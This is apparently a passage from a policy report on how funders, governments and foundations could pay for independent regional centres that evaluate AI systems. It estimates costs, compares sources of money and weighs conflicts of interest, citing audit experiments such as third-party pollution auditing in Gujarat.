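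The Global Fund hires an independent laboratory to check some of the diagnostic products that recipients order, according to its *In Vitro Diagnostics*. This is a useful precedent because the seller does not choose the laboratory. Tuberculosis software is unusually easy to approve centrally, since many countries buy it for the same task and researchers can compare its output with laboratory results. However, a place on the list does not show whether a particular clinic's staff will use the software properly.

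So the claim is right about funders' general rules, with this narrow exception. Individual loan agreements may contain stricter terms that outsiders can't see.

### How a funding condition could fail

Evaluation as a condition of funding could become an empty formality, as New York City's bias audits of hiring algorithms have. The city requires employers to commission these audits every year, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard see the result as a warning. They report that fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered published an audit, and that those that did reported acceptable results. The audits compare overall selection rates between groups, so a system can pass and still treat some people badly at a particular stage of hiring.

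Buyers may not notice if it does. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* quotes a report in which suppliers complained that competitors advertised only their most favourable results, while some buyers did not know enough to tell which results mattered. A contract should therefore name the measures, the groups and the pass mark in advance, as in the chatbot test described earlier.

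The cost would fall most heavily on small developers, while a large technology company would hardly notice it. Grading a simple chatbot's answers in one language would add about 8 percent to GIZ's estimate of the cost of building it, and grading them in ten languages would add 80 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, on American government grants, warns that burdensome AI rules can deter good applicants, and that agencies may be unable to monitor AI once they have paid for it.

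Pooling evaluation money across projects would let a funder pay for full tests of the most dangerous systems. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects of $500,000 each and reserves 2 percent, or $1 million, for evaluation. An equal split would give each project $10,000, which is more than a light assessment needs but far too little for a full test in several languages. The funder could instead give every project a light assessment for perhaps $2,000 and spend the remaining $800,000 on full tests of the ten most dangerous systems, at $80,000 each.

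A lender that makes evaluation a condition of funding may also end up deciding what counts as harm. A government that needs a loan will probably accept whatever test the lender asks for, even if the test reflects the worries of voters in Berlin or Washington more than those of its own citizens. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this danger and say that evaluation capacity must belong to the regions where people use the systems. To put that into practice, a regional board could set the pass marks, and the lender could check only that the test took place.

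The lender has a conflict of interest too. A finding that a welfare algorithm is harming people embarrasses both the ministry and the bank that approved the loan. A publication clause makes the report harder to suppress, but the bank could still hire a lenient evaluator.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and let them know that others might repeat their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that these auditors' reports became much more accurate and that the factories reduced their pollution. AI faults are harder to measure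 than pollution, but a group of funders could easily pool evaluators' fees and assign evaluators at random.

The proposal would benefit those who wrote it, because Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, as the paper discloses. The paper does not estimate how much harm audits prevent for the money they cost. A funder could find out by introducing the condition gradually, choosing at random which eligible projects get a full evaluation first, and then comparing the faults and complaints that emerge in both groups.

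### What a centre might cost

All these payments would be for individual evaluations, but a centre also needs staff, computers and test materials between evaluations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the government AI safety institutes at $10 million a year, with a few dozen staff.

Actual budgets vary a good deal. Dias reports $65 million for Britain in 2025. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, and the United States Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new American institute in the 2024 financial year. The $10 million average looks too low if it includes Britain, because ten institutes would then have $100 million between them, leaving less than $4 million for each of the other nine. Still, $10 million would be enough for a substantial regional centre. The table shows one way to spend it, using assumed prices.

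| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 40 people at $60,000 | $2.4 million |
| Computing and access to models | | $0.8 million |
| Offices, travel, legal work and publication | | $0.8 million |
| Full tests | 50 at $80,000, including graders and live trials | $4 million |
| Retests after updates | 100 at $10,000 | $1 million |
| Share of one trial of health or other outcomes | | $1 million |
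| Total | | $10 million |

The first three items, $4 million in all, are core costs that the centre would have to pay even in a year when nobody sent it a system to test. A smaller centre could begin with six specialists and a handful of tests, but its budget would still be split between core costs and the cost of each test.

### Other ways to pay

Anyone who pays for a centre gains influence over it, and that influence is most dangerous when the centre has just found something the payer would prefer to hide.

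| Source | Who gains influence | How steady the money is | If a finding offends the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation as a funding condition | The funder, especially if it chooses the evaluator | Varies with the number of new projects | It can delay publication or use another evaluator next time |
| Member states' budgets | The host and the largest contributors | Fairly steady if pledges last several years | A government can pay late or leave |
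| Fees from developers or deployers | Frequent customers | Varies with demand | The customer can go elsewhere |
| Levy on suppliers | Governments that set the rate, and suppliers that lobby them | Varies with AI sales | A supplier must keep paying but can lobby for a lower rate |
| Philanthropic core grant | The foundation | Steady until the grant ends | The foundation may not renew it |
| Endowment | The original donors, then the trustees | Steady, apart from investment losses | The donor cannot take the money back |

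If ten member states split the $10 million annual cost equally, each would pay $1 million. That is half of India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety, so smaller countries would probably need a lower rate. A government could stop paying after its welfare system failed a test, just as some UN members withhold their dues for other reasons. To survive the loss of one government's contribution, the centre could require pledges of at least five years, keep a reserve worth six months' spending, and limit each country's share to a fifth of the budget.

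Fees work best when the customer needs the result, as exporters do when they pay for accredited laboratory tests. Who pays also matters, because a developer wants its system to pass and may want the confidentiality that TEF-Health offers. A ministry that has not yet bought the system has more reason to want an accurate result, because it can still refuse to buy. After the launch, the ministry's interests become much closer to the developer's. A centre that charges fees should therefore charge deployers before they buy, and publish the result whoever pays.

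Governments could fund testing through a levy that requires AI suppliers to pay a small percentage of every public contract. A 1 percent levy would raise $10 million a year from $1 billion of public AI purchases, a total few regions are likely to reach soon. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover part of the levy, so taxpayers would bear some of the cost. Each member country might also need to pass its own law, and foreign suppliers could ask their governments to treat the levy as a trade barrier. The main advantage is that a supplier would owe the same amount whether its products passed or failed.

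Philanthropy can start a centre quickly, but most grants are small and temporary. Gates Foundation's *Center for Global Development* (2025) records $803,714 over 19 months for tools to evaluate AI in development. Gates Foundation's *International Food Policy Research Institute* (2026) records a larger grant of $2.54 million over 48 months to study AI farm advice in Africa and Asia. These grants provide roughly $510,000 and $635,000 a year, so a centre with an annual budget of $10 million would need between 16 and 20 of them at any time. Both recipients are in Washington, so the grants do little to build testing organisations in the regions concerned.

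Dependence on a single foundation would be risky even if its grants were larger. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. The partnership offers grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that many public services will come to depend on one commercial model whose developer also supplies the benchmarks. If the foundation also paid a regional centre's core costs, the centre might have to fail a product that its main funder was helping to spread. There is no evidence that the foundation would interfere, but the centre's staff might be reluctant to fail the product because the foundation paid their salaries.

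A donor could instead give a large endowment once and fund the centre from the investment income. At a withdrawal rate of 4 percent a year, covering the whole $10 million would require an endowment of $250 million, and covering the core costs alone would require $100 million. Money on that scale exists, since Current AI, a public-interest fund launched in Paris in 2025, started with $400 million. But few donors would put so much into one testing centre before it had done any testing.

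An endowment best protects a centre after it reports a bad finding, although the original donor can still shape the centre through its founding rules and first trustees. The investments must be chosen carefully, because an ordinary share portfolio would include several of the companies whose models the centre tests. Guaranteed income also removes some of the pressure to be useful, so the trustees should publish how long ministries wait for results.

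The most practical funding mix for a first regional centre is probably multi-year pledges from governments and several foundations for core costs, with deployers or their funders paying for individual tests. An endowment could later cover the core costs, once the centre had a record to show donors.

### How far the money would go

Funders spend an estimated $350 million to $600 million a year on AI. Reserving a fixed share of that for evaluation would provide the following amounts.

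| Share for evaluation | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $7 million | $12 million |
| 5 percent | $17.5 million | $30 million |

Five regional centres at $10 million each would cost $50 million a year. Even 5 percent of the higher estimate would pay for only three. Funders would have to reserve between 8 and 14 percent to pay for all five. The estimate is uncertain, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not explain how they reached it.

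The proposed Global Fund for AI could cover the same five centres more easily. The centres would cost $200 million over four years, about 7 percent of the fund if it raised $3 billion, or 20 percent if it raised only $1 billion.

Government spending could be a much larger source of funding. Brazil's national AI plan alone commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent for oversight and governance. Two percent of the plan would be $85 million. A flat percentage would be a crude way to set the amount, because much of the plan will not pay for systems that judge or advise people, but the size of the budget suggests that purchasing rules could matter more than aid.

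Funding for audits would not necessarily go to a centre, however. If a hundred grant agreements each set aside 2 percent for evaluation, each recipient would have a small budget that it could spend on a consultant, a university or a foreign audit firm. The centre might win some of this work, but to recover its whole $10 million from 50 full tests, it would have to charge $200,000 for each one. A firm that did not maintain shared question sets or retest systems after updates could charge $80,000 and win the contract.

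Funders that want a centre would therefore have to pay for it explicitly. With $7 million, the lowest amount in the table, they could cover one centre's $4 million in core costs and spend the other $3 million on about 37 full tests. Other evaluators could compete for those tests, as long as they used the centre's published methods and handed over their questions afterwards. If funders didn't cover the core costs, they could buy 87 separate audits with the same $7 million but be left with no permanent body to repeat any of them.
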